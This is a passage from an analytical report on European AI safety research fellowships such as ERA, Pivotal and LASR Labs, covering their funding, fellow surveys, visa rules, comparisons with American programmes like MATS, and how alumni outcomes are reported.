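LASR Labs' share is harder to establish. Open Philanthropy gave it £230,010 ($288,732) directly. It also benefited from a £1,256,600 ($1,635,580) grant to Arcadia Impact in October 2024, but Good Ventures' *Arcadia Impact — EA and AI Group Support in London* shows that the grant also paid for another office, effective altruism groups in London and other AI safety projects.

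Open Philanthropy also pays for much of the office where Pivotal's and LASR Labs' fellows work. It gave the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) $237,000 in November 2023. Its *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* lists three more grants, of £640,000 over two years for the office, £563,600 for general support, and £1,268,000 in March 2025. The four grants total about $3.4 million, more than twice the total for Pivotal's fellowships.

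LISA opened in September 2023 near Old Street in London. It provides desks, meeting rooms, phone booths and catering, and residents have access at any hour. Organisations can apply for membership, which lets them reserve desks or private offices and run seasonal programmes in the building, according to LISA's *Membership overview*. LISA also holds workshops, hackathons and talks. Its early speakers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. A programme with 15 or 25 fellows might struggle to attract such speakers by itself.

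In an early request for funding, LISA put the cost of its staff and a basic office for 120 researchers at $1.22 million a year, or about $10,000 per researcher. At that rate, 25 desks would cost Pivotal about $254,000 for a full year but only $88,000 for the 18 weeks of two fellowship rounds. Sharing could therefore save at most $166,000. The real saving is probably smaller, because a programme without a permanent office could instead rent space for a few months, though at a higher monthly price. Fellows on extensions also need desks between rounds. Sharing works best when programmes run at different times, but Pivotal and LASR Labs both had full cohorts in late July and August 2026.

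These are LISA's own costs, and the programmes may pay less. LISA's funding request included a further $1.06 million a year to subsidise space for individual researchers and new organisations. If Pivotal's desks were subsidised in 2024, each of its places that summer really cost more than $26,400, and the same funder paid the difference through LISA.

### Depending on one large funder

A large funder willing to take risks can support a programme before it has much of a record. In 2019 Open Philanthropy made its first grant, of $250,000, to the student side project at Stanford that became MATS. The first MATS cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. The Cambridge programme received its 2022 grant after a single summer round, which its own organisers had found unsatisfactory. A government research council would probably have wanted more evidence. Repeated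 grants then let the programmes keep experienced staff and plan winter rounds.

The relationship is very unequal, however. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, and its grant to ERA was less than 0.25% of that. Ending the grant would save the funder little but might force ERA to cancel a cohort. A change in the funder's policy could also affect several programmes at once. A London programme that found another donor for its stipends might still lose its office if LISA's funding fell.

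Coefficient Giving has shown no sign of planning such a cut. Its spending on technical AI safety more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. But the fellowship grants came from a separate budget for building the field, and Coefficient Giving warned in March 2026 that its AI giving might not grow much that year. Its staff have limited time, and some teams may spend it on starting new organisations instead of expanding grants to existing ones. The latest grants to ERA and LISA date from 2025, so they don't show who is paying for the higher winter 2027 stipends.

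Dependence on a funder can also influence what fellows study, even if the funder never gives instructions. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team has a plan based on protective equipment, safer buildings, detection of unknown pathogens and rapid medical countermeasures. The team also works on the dangers of mirror bacteria. All five subjects are among the eight in Pivotal's biodefence fellowship, which has had mentors from Coefficient Giving. Pivotal may simply have found the plan convincing, and there are good arguments for it. But an organisation that disagreed with the plan would have reason to worry about its next grant, and if the plan is mistaken, programmes that follow it will train people for the wrong work.

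The funder's chief executive recognises this danger and writes that he wants to avoid treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" who carry out the funder's vision. He values their knowledge of local conditions. This aim is sensible, but grantees are in a poor position to complain if the funder falls short of it.

Other donors have helped, mostly in the early stages. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the first Swiss round, and Lightspeed Grants shared the cost of LISA's first six months with Open Philanthropy. In early 2025, LISA advertised for a chief executive whose job would include finding more donors and developing other income. LISA wanted someone with experience of raising money from funders such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, the Foresight Institute or government initiatives. These are potential funders, and the list doesn't show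 that any of them had given LISA money.

Coefficient Giving is becoming less dependent on Good Ventures. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from other donors, over twice as much as the year before. This could protect the programmes if Good Ventures reduced its giving, but it would protect them less from a mistaken judgement by Coefficient Giving's staff, who also advise the new donors.

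## What fellows said they gained

In the summer of 2022, before they specialised in AI, the Stanford, Swiss and Cambridge programmes gave their fellows the same questionnaires. No later comparison of such programmes seems to be as direct. L Rudolf L, who wrote up the results, had helped design Cambridge's application process but did not run the fellowship day to day.

### Who answered

The organisers sent questionnaires at the start, middle and end. Of the 78 fellows in the three programmes, 68 answered at least one and 50 answered the last.

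To keep the answers anonymous, each fellow made up a code from personal details and had to reproduce it on every questionnaire. Two pairs of fellows had matching codes, so the organisers discarded those four sets of answers. Many others skipped a questionnaire or failed to reproduce their code. The organisers could link only 25 of the 50 final questionnaires to first ones, and only 20 people completed all three.

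The results on how individuals changed come from 25 fellows, about a third of the total, or roughly eight per programme. They may not be typical, since fellows who had lost interest were probably less likely to fill in a third questionnaire. The organisers didn't ask which programme people belonged to until the last questionnaire, so they couldn't tell whether one programme had lost more respondents than another.

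### Little change in plans or confidence

At the start and end of the programme, fellows estimated the probability that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average began at about 0.8 and did not rise. Swiss fellows started about one standard deviation lower, and their estimates changed more. Four lowered their estimates considerably, though the largest increase came from a Swiss fellow.

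With only 25 people, the survey could easily have missed a small rise. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.15, the average change would have a margin of error of about 0.06, so a true increase from 0.80 to 0.84 would have been hard to distinguish from no change.

Fellows also rated how comfortable they would feel taking on a significant research project, on a scale from 1 to 10. The organisers defined this as at least a year's work in which the fellow would have a mentor but would need to produce many of the ideas. Many fellows became slightly more comfortable, but a few became much less so, and the average hardly changed. In all three programmes, comfort with entrepreneurial projects, such as starting a charity or running a large event, rose more than comfort with research, although these were research programmes.

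In the last questionnaire, fellows rated how much the programme had developed their research skills. A score of 5 meant the gain they would expect from an academic research internship of the same length. The average was 5.7, which L Rudolf L took to mean that the two were roughly equal. However, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5, so fellows with no strong opinion who picked a middle score would have produced a similar average. Some fellows may never have done an academic internship and could only guess what one would have taught them.

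Fellows were more positive when they chose the most valuable parts of the programme from a list. Contacts, learning to do research, and becoming a stronger candidate for academic jobs ranked highest, while better prospects in industry ranked lower. Each fellow had one point, split equally among the items they ticked, so someone who ticked four gave each a quarter of a point, even if contacts had mattered far more to them than the other three. The ranking is a rough guide to what fellows valued, but it can't show what share of the benefit came from meeting people. Asking fellows to divide 100% among the items would have been better.

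Fellows' views of the risks changed a little over the summer. AI was by far the most common choice for the greatest existential risk at both the start and the end, while climate change became a less common choice. The programmes' later focus on AI therefore matched what many fellows already believed in 2022.

### A ceiling, humility or no learning?

The simplest explanation for the flat career estimates is that people who already put their chances of a career in the field at 0.8 had limited room to become more committed. The Swiss results give this some support. L Rudolf L suggested that the Swiss fellows were less committed because their programme had chosen from a much smaller pool of applicants. Naomi Nederlof agreed that this was possible but added that her team had deliberately given some places to newcomers. The Swiss cohort therefore probably included more people who were still undecided,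 some of whom may have decided against the career.

The organiser of a similar fellowship at the University of Chicago reported a much more striking change that summer. About two-thirds of the Chicago fellows were new to existential risk or effective altruism. Those who had not known about existential risk came to see work on it as far more important, and many wrote that they now intended to do it. One of Cambridge's organisers replied that Cambridge had so many applicants for each place that it might have selected more strongly for people who were already engaged.

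These results are compatible if a fellowship mainly changes the minds of newcomers. But the Chicago programme used its own questionnaire, which asked fellows to rate how important and familiar the subject was. Those ratings are much easier to change than a five-year work plan. Almost any course on existential risk would make a newcomer more familiar with it. The organiser also did not report how many of the new intentions lasted beyond the summer.

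A fall in commitment can be a useful result, since a fellow who discovers in eight weeks that research doesn't suit them may have avoided an unhappy doctorate. The average could therefore stay the same even if the programme helped some fellows by encouraging them and others by putting them off.

A ceiling doesn't explain the research ratings as well, because a few fellows became much less comfortable. Their standards may have risen. Zhao and D'Eon (2020), in *Five ways to get a grip on grouped self-assessments of competence*, reviewed 27 articles that used self-ratings to evaluate medical training. Eighteen measured confidence or comfort, which Zhao and D'Eon consider a poor substitute for asking people what they can do. Nineteen used ratings from before the training, which are hard to compare with later ones because people judge themselves by a different standard once they have learned more,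 an effect known as response shift. A student who has only written essays might give 8 for comfort with a year-long project, spend a summer struggling with one, and give 8 again with a much better idea of what the work involves.

Zhao and D'Eon recommend asking people after the training what they can do now, and then what they could do before it. *Communication skills training and the conceptual structure of empathy among medical students*, a study of 295 students at three Japanese universities, used this method but acknowledged that participants may misremember and tend to think they must have learned something.

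Both problems could have affected the 2022 survey. Fellows' ratings from before and after the programme stayed flat, as they might if standards had risen. The questions fellows answered only at the end produced more favourable results, as they would if fellows wanted to believe the summer had been worthwhile. The larger rise in comfort with entrepreneurship is consistent with rising standards, because fellows had just found out how hard research was and had probably learned much less about how hard it is to run an organisation. But they had also started less comfortable with entrepreneurship, so they had more room to improve.

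It is also possible that many fellows learned little about research. Self-ratings can rise a good deal over a short programme. ARENA, a four-week taught course at LISA, reported that its participants' confidence in specific tasks in designing language model evaluations rose from 4.2 to 9.0 out of 10. *Comparing undergraduate research experiences before, during, and after the COVID-19 quarantine* (Escobedo, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 93 students on the first and last days of a four-week summer research programme in California. Their belief in their ability to do research increased significantly.

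Neither case is closely comparable to the 2022 fellowships. ARENA asked about narrow skills that it had just taught, and the California programme introduced undergraduates and community-college students to research. The 2022 fellows were selected competitively for research ability and answered one broad question about a year-long project. Rising standards and a high starting point probably explain much of the flat result, but the survey gives little evidence that research skills improved. ERA's fellows the following summer also rated their gain in skills well below their gain in knowledge.

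L Rudolf L thought that settling the matter would require a measure other than fellows' self-ratings. The easiest would be to ask mentors whether each fellow had improved, though mentors may be generous about people they have helped. A stricter test would be for outsiders to mark short research proposals that fellows wrote in the first and last weeks, without knowing when each was written.

### Mentors, project ideas and teams

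Almost all the fellows found their mentors friendly. Their ratings of how useful the mentors had been were generally good but formed two clusters. There may have been two distinct groups of mentors, but the wording of the scale could also explain the clusters. The organisers had labelled the lowest score, 1, "not very useful", so a mildly disappointed fellow could reasonably have chosen it. Swiss mentors scored slightly lower on average for both friendliness and usefulness, though scores varied a lot.

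Nearly every Stanford fellow claimed less than half the credit for their project idea, while most Cambridge fellows claimed more than half. This is unsurprising, since Stanford had not asked applicants for a project proposal, whereas Cambridge looked for mentors to suit the project each fellow wanted to do. A minority of fellows said the idea had come mostly from someone other than themselves or their mentor. Programme staff are one likely source, since Shiralkar wrote before the summer that her team had been compiling lists of projects in Cambridge.

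Only a few fellows worked in teams, but many of the others thought a team would have made them more productive and the summer more enjoyable. A smaller number preferred to work alone, and many had mixed feelings or no strong view. No one who had worked in a team thought they would have achieved more, or had more fun, alone. L Rudolf L concluded that more fellows should work in teams.

This is good evidence for letting fellows team up when they want to, but weaker evidence for requiring it, as LASR Labs now does, because the people in the few 2022 teams may already have wanted to work together. Fellows working alone were also comparing a real project and its frustrations with an imaginary team in which everyone did their share.

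### What remote fellows missed

The three programmes differed most in how much time fellows spent together. Cambridge's was fully residential, while the Swiss one was largely remote apart from its opening week and closing weekend. Stanford had some fellows on site and others remote, and planned to bring everyone together for a week in late July, about six weeks after the start.

At the end, the organisers asked each fellow how many others in the programme they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, such as an introduction or advice on an application, and how many they expected to stay in touch with.

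| Average answer | Fully remote | Partly in person | Fully in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows they could ask for a career favour | 4 | About 10 | About 10 |
| Fellows they expected to stay in touch with | 2 | About 5 | About 5 |
| Feeling of belonging to the group | Clearly lower | High | High |

Women made up 14% to 30% of respondents, depending on the programme. They felt as much a part of the group as men did and could ask as many people for favours.

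Fellows who met in person for only part of the programme did about as well on all three measures as those who were together throughout. The Swiss organisers had wanted to test this, and the result suggests that a week or so in person may be enough to form most of the useful contacts within a cohort. People who have cooked together or argued over dinner in the first week presumably have more reason to keep in touch by message than those who have met only on video calls.

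The fully remote group must have been very small, however. Nearly all of its members came from Stanford, whose respondents were split almost evenly among the three groups. Even if all 33 Stanford fellows had answered, only about 11 would have been fully remote. At the survey's overall response rate, the figure would be about seven. Some of them may have stayed at home because of a job, a family or a distant time zone, any of which would also have left them less time to make friends.

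Other research programmes have had better results at a distance. The California programme was in person in 2019 and fully remote in 2020, and Escobedo and colleagues found that students' sense of belonging rose despite the change. *A cyber-linked undergraduate research experience in computational biomolecular structure prediction and design* reports that two cohorts of students in different places felt as strong a sense of community as students in two in-person programmes. Everyone in the California programme was remote in 2020, whereas Stanford's remote fellows had colleagues who saw each other every day, which may have made it harder for the remote fellows to feel part of the group.

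If a programme's main aim is to introduce fellows to each other, these results make ten weeks of shared accommodation hard to justify. The Swiss programme apparently achieved much the same with only a week and a weekend in person. But fully in-person fellows enjoyed the summer more, by about one point out of ten, and the survey did not establish whether they also did better research. A research manager who sees a fellow every day may notice sooner that a project is in trouble.

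The organisers also asked only about contacts with other fellows, but meeting researchers from other organisations is one of the main attractions of an office like LISA. ARENA's participants rated the value of being at LISA 9.6 out of 10, the highest score ARENA had recorded for it. Someone who spent only a week in London would meet fewer of those researchers and be less likely to run into them again.

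One current programme is close to the Swiss model of 2022. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers* (2026) offers students and early-career researchers a "sprint week" in July, after which they continue their projects remotely until September. The programme, known as MARS, has no stipend, but the organisers cover flights, accommodation, meals and visas for the week, and computing where a project needs it. The invitation gives the location as Cambridge, but Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) gave it as Oxford in a notice to Oxford's mathematics students.

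When recruiting mentors for the 2025 round, the MARS organisers said that mentors and participants had mostly liked the in-person week because it gave projects momentum. They expected mentors to spend about ten hours on a project that week and then hold weekly check-ins, so a fellow can get a lot of advice while the question is still easy to change. The format also allows MARS to offer more than 20 projects without finding desks for everyone all summer. But MARS is unpaid, so applicants need another income or must fit the research around a job or a degree.

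### High satisfaction scores

Fellows in 2022 rated their enjoyment between 8 and 9 out of 10 on average, with Cambridge about a point above the other two programmes. Stipends were worth roughly $6,000 to $7,500, and all but two respondents were happy with them.

More recent programmes get similar scores. In its call for summer 2026, Pivotal reported that fellows rated it 8.8 out of 10 for quality and 9.1 for likelihood of recommending it to a peer. Its net promoter score was 64. This is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 to the recommendation question, minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. MATS had a slightly higher rating of 9.2 and a net promoter score of 74 from its winter 2023–24 cohort, but in a group of 25 the ten-point difference would amount to two or three people.

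Pivotal warns that satisfaction scores are easy to game and are not the same as research impact. Even without meaning to mislead, a programme can get a better score by asking fellows on the last evening, when they are celebrating, than six months later. Fellows who hope for an extension or a reference also have a reason to rate the programme highly.

In 2022, one Cambridge fellow rated the programme 7 out of 10 for enjoyment but rated the gain in research skills at only 1 out of 10. The fellow claimed to have lost 200 hours to the programme's organisational problems, about half of a ten-week fellowship at 40 hours a week.

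## How the European and American programmes fit together

Many applicants to ERA, Pivotal or LASR Labs also apply to fellowships in the United States. The largest of these, MATS, has about 120 places in a single round, 50% more than the three European programmes combined. The European programmes could still add something if they took people the American ones can't or don't take, or gave fellows access to institutions that are hard to reach from California.

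### Four American programmes

MATS pairs its fellows with about 100 mentors per cohort, mostly in Berkeley and partly in London. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and roughly 5.5% received an offer. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short and scored the rest against set criteria. In the experimental track, the top 600 or so then applied to particular mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. Pivotal uses the same mentor-first method without the central screening stage. In autumn 2026 MATS added a biosecurity track and one for people who want to start organisations, and it is moving to three rounds a year.

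The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) has an office beside Harvard in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its summer fellows spend nine weeks with mentors from universities such as Harvard and MIT or from think tanks such as RAND (Ogar, 2026, *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety 2026 (Fully-funded)*). The fellowship's three main tracks match ERA's, and a fourth covers the economics of advanced AI, including its effects on growth and jobs. AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026* puts the cohort at 30. Earlier rounds had up to 15 fellows, so this figure is consistent with CBAI's job advertisement *Research Program Associate, AI Safety*, which mentions doubling the cohort.

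The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) still takes fellows who study nuclear weapons. *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* invites projects on AI, nuclear security or both, and argues that nuclear researchers have neglected what happens after a bomb goes off, including nuclear winter and civil defence. Fellows choose their own question and approach possible mentors, with help from staff. A year earlier, the university also listed pathogens and migration caused by climate change as subjects.

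Stanford's programme, the sister of the Cambridge and Swiss ones, still covers the original range of subjects, from nuclear war to climate change, but now admits only Stanford students and requires them to be on campus. ERA narrowed its subject but continued to recruit worldwide.

The table compares the four programmes in summer 2026.

| Programme | Dates | Fellows | Stipend | Subjects | Visa terms |
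|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | June–August (12 weeks) | About 120 | $15,000 | AI safety and governance | Open to all nationalities |
| CBAI | 8 June – 10 August (9 weeks) | 30 | $10,000 | AI safety, governance and economics | No sponsorship |
| XLab | 15 June – 22 August (10 weeks) | 15–20 | $10,000 | AI and nuclear security | No sponsorship |
| Stanford | 22 June – 28 August (10 weeks) | Not stated | $8,000 | AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate | Stanford students only |

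MATS, CBAI and XLab also provide housing, though CBAI does so only for people from outside its area. MATS has since raised its pay by 28%, to $6,400 a month for the round that starts in January 2027. That is about $1,600 a week (around £1,230 at $1.30 to the pound), slightly more than LASR Labs pays, and LASR's fellows have to pay their own rent. Computing budgets differ far more. A technical fellow at MATS can spend up to $16,000 a month, whereas Pivotal budgeted at least £2,500 per fellow for a whole round.

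### Visas

Students with no right to work in the United States can't take a place at CBAI in Boston or XLab in Chicago. CBAI accepts foreign students who are already at American universities and have permission to work, but it could not sponsor visas in 2026, according to *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*. XLab has had a similar rule since at least 2023, according to *Applications open! UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory’s 2023 Summer Research Fellowship*. In Britain, GovAI and LASR Labs sponsor or support visas, and ERA offers help with them.

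The argument fails for the largest programme, MATS, which is clearly open to foreigners. It supports fellows through the J-1, an American visa for exchange visitors, and reports that roughly half its fellows are international. In a cohort of 120, that is about 60 people, nearly twice as many as ERA admits in total, though some of them may already have been living in the United States.

MATS has also used London to get around American visa rules. In its review of the extension it ran from April to July 2024, MATS said that foreigners could usually visit the United States for only about three months, but could get a visa to do independent research in London for up to six. Of the 36 fellows on that extension, about 16 worked at LISA and about four in Berkeley. The other 16 or so worked remotely, mainly for visa or personal reasons. For the main programme, *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* offers London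 as a fallback for anyone who can't get an American visa.

About a third of ERA's 2023 cohort came from the United States, so ERA did more than take in people whom American immigration rules had kept out. Some of the Americans may have preferred Cambridge, and others may have failed to get a place at home.

Visa rules matter more for subjects that the European programmes have dropped. Both of the American programmes that still accept work on nuclear war are closed to most Europeans, so a European student who wants to spend a summer studying nuclear winter may have no programme to apply to.

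### Clay's 647 profiles

Another possibility is that European programmes take people at an earlier stage, some of whom later move on to MATS. Christopher Clay, a mathematics student at Bristol, collected the best available data on this in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. He went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current or past participants in nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job, and recorded whether each person had done another fellowship before or after. The nine include MATS, ERA, Pivotal and GovAI, but not LASR Labs, CBAI or XLab.

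Clay's post almost certainly dates from between late 2025 and early February 2026. A later article puts it in January 2024, but that can't be right, because Clay uses the name Pivotal, which the Swiss programme adopted only in 2024, and credits Pivotal with 67 alumni profiles. He also mentions a project he had done "this summer", and a stored copy of the post dates from 12 February 2026. January 2026 is plausible, in which case the later writer got the year wrong.

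| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

ERA's fellows were about three times as likely as MATS's to do another fellowship afterwards. With samples of this size, chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The difference in what fellows had done before is much less certain, and so is the imbalance between other fellowships done before ERA and after it. If both orders were equally likely, 25 people would still split at least as unevenly as 17 to 8 about one time in nine.

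Clay concluded that ERA might be a "feeder" for other programmes, which surprised him because it is about as competitive as most of them. One reader who had applied to several fellowships had the same impression, and thought that MATS and GovAI expected more knowledge of the field than ERA or Pivotal did. Acceptance rates don't show this difference, since MATS accepts a larger share of its applicants than Pivotal does. However, the much longer MATS application may put people off.

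There are other explanations for the gap between ERA and MATS. MATS offers an extension of 6 to 12 months, and more than 80% of the fellows who apply get one. MATS fellows who want more time can therefore stay, whereas ERA fellows may have to join another programme. Clay's data would show that move as a second fellowship, but probably not a MATS extension. The dataset also includes current participants, who have not yet had a chance to go on to another programme, and any programme that had recently grown would have more of them.

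The data are also incomplete. Clay estimates that he found between a third and a half of all alumni, because he could include only those who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who left the field for banking might well drop it from their profile. Clay also suspects that people are less likely to list junior or less competitive programmes, which would make the "before" figures too low everywhere.

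"Earlier stage" here means new to AI safety, and many of these fellows are well into their careers. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists Ashwin Sreevatsa, a former software engineer at Google, and Girish Gupta, who trained in theoretical physics and spent a decade as an investigative journalist. Pivotal Research's fellows have ranged from an 18-year-old undergraduate to an engineer with 20 years' experience. American programmes also take beginners. Stanford accepts first-year undergraduates, and CBAI and XLab are meant partly for students. But these programmes are largely closed to people who would need a visa, so the clearest gap ERA and Pivotal can fill is for newcomers from outside the United States.

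#### Who moves where

Clay also counted direct moves between pairs of fellowships, in either direction. ERA's strongest link was with GovAI (13 moves). There were six moves between ERA and MATS, and four between Pivotal and GovAI. MATS's strongest links were with less senior programmes: 13 moves with SPAR (a part-time online research programme), nine with AI Safety Camp and seven with ARENA (the taught course at LISA).

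ERA is most closely linked to another British programme, GovAI, even though MATS has far more alumni in the dataset. ERA has 11 links for every 100 GovAI profiles and fewer than three for every 100 MATS profiles. Subject probably explains much of this difference, since GovAI works only on governance, as do many of ERA's fellows, while MATS has mostly done technical research. Clay doesn't say how many of the six links between ERA and MATS ran from ERA to MATS, so they are weak evidence that ERA prepares people for MATS.

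These counts also don't fit Clay's other figures. Only four of the 12 profiles he found from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy listed another fellowship, yet he gives nine links between that institute and GovAI. He may have counted some people twice, or included moves by people whose profiles he filed under only one programme. The ranking of the links is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

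#### Is a second fellowship a waste?

Clay thought it inefficient that more than 10% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards. One commenter on *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* compared this to undergraduates doing several internships, in different fields or at different companies, before they graduate. The same commenter had found that, on average, about 10% of each MATS cohort had already done MATS once. Another commenter saw a fellowship as money and mentoring for a career change, which might take some people three months and others six.

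The comparison with internships is good when the second fellowship teaches something different, as it did for Jazon Szabo, who went from technical programmes to political questions at ERA. It is less convincing when someone takes another placement because no job has come up. A third commenter wondered how many people return mainly for the stipend and would be better off with a grant. This matters because a repeat fellow takes a place and a mentor's time that a newcomer could have used.

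Clay made a preliminary estimate that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety. He produced it quickly, partly with AI tools and partly by eye, without formally defining AI safety work. He also estimated that about 30 alumni, or 4.5%, worked at the leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security. None of these figures shows what the same people would have done without a fellowship.

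### Nearness to British and European institutions

London has UK AISI, Google DeepMind's headquarters and several think tanks, and Brussels is two hours away by train. Fellows in London can visit such organisations more easily than fellows in Berkeley can. In 2024, for example, the MATS extension cohort visited Google DeepMind's office, met leading safety researchers and pitched their projects.

It did not lead to many jobs, though. About five months after the extension, MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company and then did so to work on safety. One had joined such a company in a technical role outside safety. Only 18 people responded, and hiring in 2024 may be a poor guide to hiring now. Pivotal lists UK AISI, GovAI and Google DeepMind among its alumni's employers but gives no numbers, so it's hard to say whether location helped.

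British institutions also recruit and mentor in California. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes one applicant's experience with seven programmes, including Astra, a fellowship at the Constellation office in Berkeley. For the Astra application, yeedrag took a written test for UK AISI and interviewed with David Lindner of Google DeepMind, which led to a place with another researcher, Scott Emmons. A technical researcher therefore doesn't have to live in London to work with people from either organisation.

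Location probably matters more for policy. Clay found seven links between GovAI and Talos Network, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy, but only four between Talos and MATS, although MATS is larger. This suggests governance fellows in Britain have closer ties to European policy work, though people who want a career in Brussels may prefer to apply to programmes nearby.

### Rounds at different times of year

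The winter rounds hardly complement each other. The three European programmes all start between 11 and 19 January 2027, as do GovAI and MATS, so nobody can do two of them. MATS, ERA and LASR Labs also closed their applications on successive Sundays in September 2026, so anyone applying to all three had to prepare the applications at about the same time.

It is easier to do one programme in summer and another in winter. Pivotal's summer 2026 round ended on 28 August, nine days before the deadline for MATS's January programme. A Pivotal fellow could apply to MATS with a finished report and a recent reference from a mentor, one of the two references MATS asks for. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 21 respondents said a mentor's reference was one way the programme had helped them, and 30 said the same of a stronger CV. A first fellowship in Europe could presumably help in the same ways.

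Doing ERA before MATS is less convenient than doing it after. MATS will open applications for summer 2027 on 17 December, and its deadline for the previous summer was 18 January. If the next deadline is around the same date, someone starting at ERA in January would have to apply to MATS before doing any research at ERA.

MATS's new autumn round ran from 28 September to 4 December 2026. It fills a gap, since none of the three European programmes starts a round in autumn. But applications closed on 7 June, three weeks before Pivotal's summer fellows arrived, so anyone planning to go straight from London to Berkeley had to apply before starting in London.

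### Competition for applicants

People were already asking in 2021 whether Europe needed its own programmes. The Long-Term Future Fund, explaining its grant for the first Swiss round, noted that Stanford and other centres ran similar programmes and accepted applicants from anywhere. It was unclear how many promising students at Swiss universities would fail to get into those programmes. A reader replied that the Swiss programme had ended up drawing on a wider pool than Swiss universities, and the fund's author agreed.

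Later events partly answered the fund's doubt. The Swiss programme used university newsletters to reach newcomers, many of whom would probably never have applied to Stanford. Its first round also took overflow students referred by other programmes. Pivotal can still take such referrals in London, but it gave up much of its ability to reach newcomers when it left Switzerland.

The programmes cooperated a little in 2023. ERA forwarded some of its candidates to MATS, XLab and the Swiss programme, and thought there might be better ways to coordinate applications. The XLab referrals could help only candidates who already had the right to work in the United States. ERA also faced competition, as some applicants held offers from elsewhere that were about to expire.

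yeedrag's experience suggests that the same people now apply on both sides of the Atlantic. ERA offered yeedrag a place and LASR Labs an interview in its final round, but yeedrag turned both down for Astra in order to work in Berkeley. The seven applications took about 61 hours in total, 22 of them for MATS and only 3.5 for ERA. Astra and MATS shared references and the score from one coding test, which saved some time. LASR Labs used a different test from the same company, so yeedrag had to sit that as well.

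One applicant's case doesn't show how often people choose America over Britain. When someone does, ERA may lose little, because it rejects so many applicants that it should have plenty of able people in reserve. The main loss is the time that staff and mentors spent interviewing that person. The programmes could reduce this waste by accepting each other's tests, as MATS and Astra do, or by making their offers on the same day.

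Competition may also be good for fellows. MATS and LASR Labs both raised their stipends for January 2027, and either could lose applicants if the other paid much more.

### Competition for mentors

Mentors are harder to replace than fellows. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that AI safety organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise juniors. MATS needs about 100 mentors for each cohort. A Google DeepMind researcher who can spare two hours a week and gives them to a LASR Labs team may have no time left to mentor for MATS.

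London also hosts more programmes than it used to. MATS now says it works from both Berkeley and London, though it doesn't publish how many fellows are in each city. The PIBBSS fellowship, which brings people from fields such as neuroscience, philosophy and evolutionary biology into AI safety, held its summer 2026 round in London. PIBBSS takes about 20 fellows and looks mainly for people with a doctorate or similar research experience, so it probably competes with ERA and Pivotal for only a few applicants. But each PIBBSS fellow works closely with a mentor, and Pivotal, LASR Labs, GovAI and MATS were also looking for mentors that summer. PIBBSS's next round runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027.

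The supply of mentoring is somewhat flexible. A researcher may be free in one season and busy in the next, and a team of four at LASR Labs can share one supervisor. Some mentors would never have worked with a fellow in Berkeley. A Cambridge academic may be willing to meet a fellow who works ten minutes away, and a British lawyer who has never heard of MATS may know a great deal about company liability. European programmes expand the supply of training most when they recruit people like these. Recruiting a well-known interpretability researcher who already mentors for MATS may only move that person's spare hours from one fellow to another.

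## Whether the programmes add researchers the field needs

LASR Labs, Pivotal and ERA all tell applicants what earlier fellows went on to do, but only LASR Labs gives a percentage. It says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, at employers such as UK AISI, Apollo Research and OpenAI. It used the same figure when recruiting for summer 2026. Neither call for applications gives the number of alumni, the date of the count or a definition of safety work.

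Those details could matter a lot. Suppose a programme has 100 alumni, 60 answer its survey, and 54 of those work in safety. The programme can truthfully report that 90% of respondents work in safety, but if only half of the other 40 alumni do, the share of all alumni is 74%. LASR Labs may have traced all its alumni, in which case 90% is a very good result. Even then, "gone on to work in" could include someone who took a six-month contract and then left the field.

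Pivotal had 129 alumni from seven cohorts by spring 2026. It names nine places where some of them have worked, three organisations that alumni founded, and four institutions where others started doctorates. One of the nine places is Anthropic's fellowship, another training programme. The list doesn't show how many of the 129 stayed in the field, which could be 20 or 120.

ERA has had more than 200 fellows and names 27 who work on risks from advanced AI, including four at GovAI and three at UK AISI. ERA presents these people as a selection, so 27 is a minimum, and the list doesn't show what the other fellows do. Parts of the list are also out of date. For example, it places Claire Dennis at GovAI, but a profile on the same page places her at Microsoft. Iyngkarran Kumar, a 2023 fellow quoted without a name, said they would probably not have their current job without ERA. That job was a year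 as a research assistant at another organisation, and ERA now lists Kumar at GovAI.

ERA was more careful when it first published that quotation in 2023. It warned that its six alumni profiles were neither proof of impact nor a representative sample, and it included a fellow who was unsure about staying in the field. ERA also said it was carrying out an impact evaluation that it might publish, but it does not appear to have published one.

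### An audit of 17 programmes

In the second half of 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited what 17 talent programmes had published about their results. The audit included ERA, LASR Labs, MATS and ARENA, but not Pivotal or GovAI. The auditor used AI to find the claims, then checked each figure against the programme's own pages.

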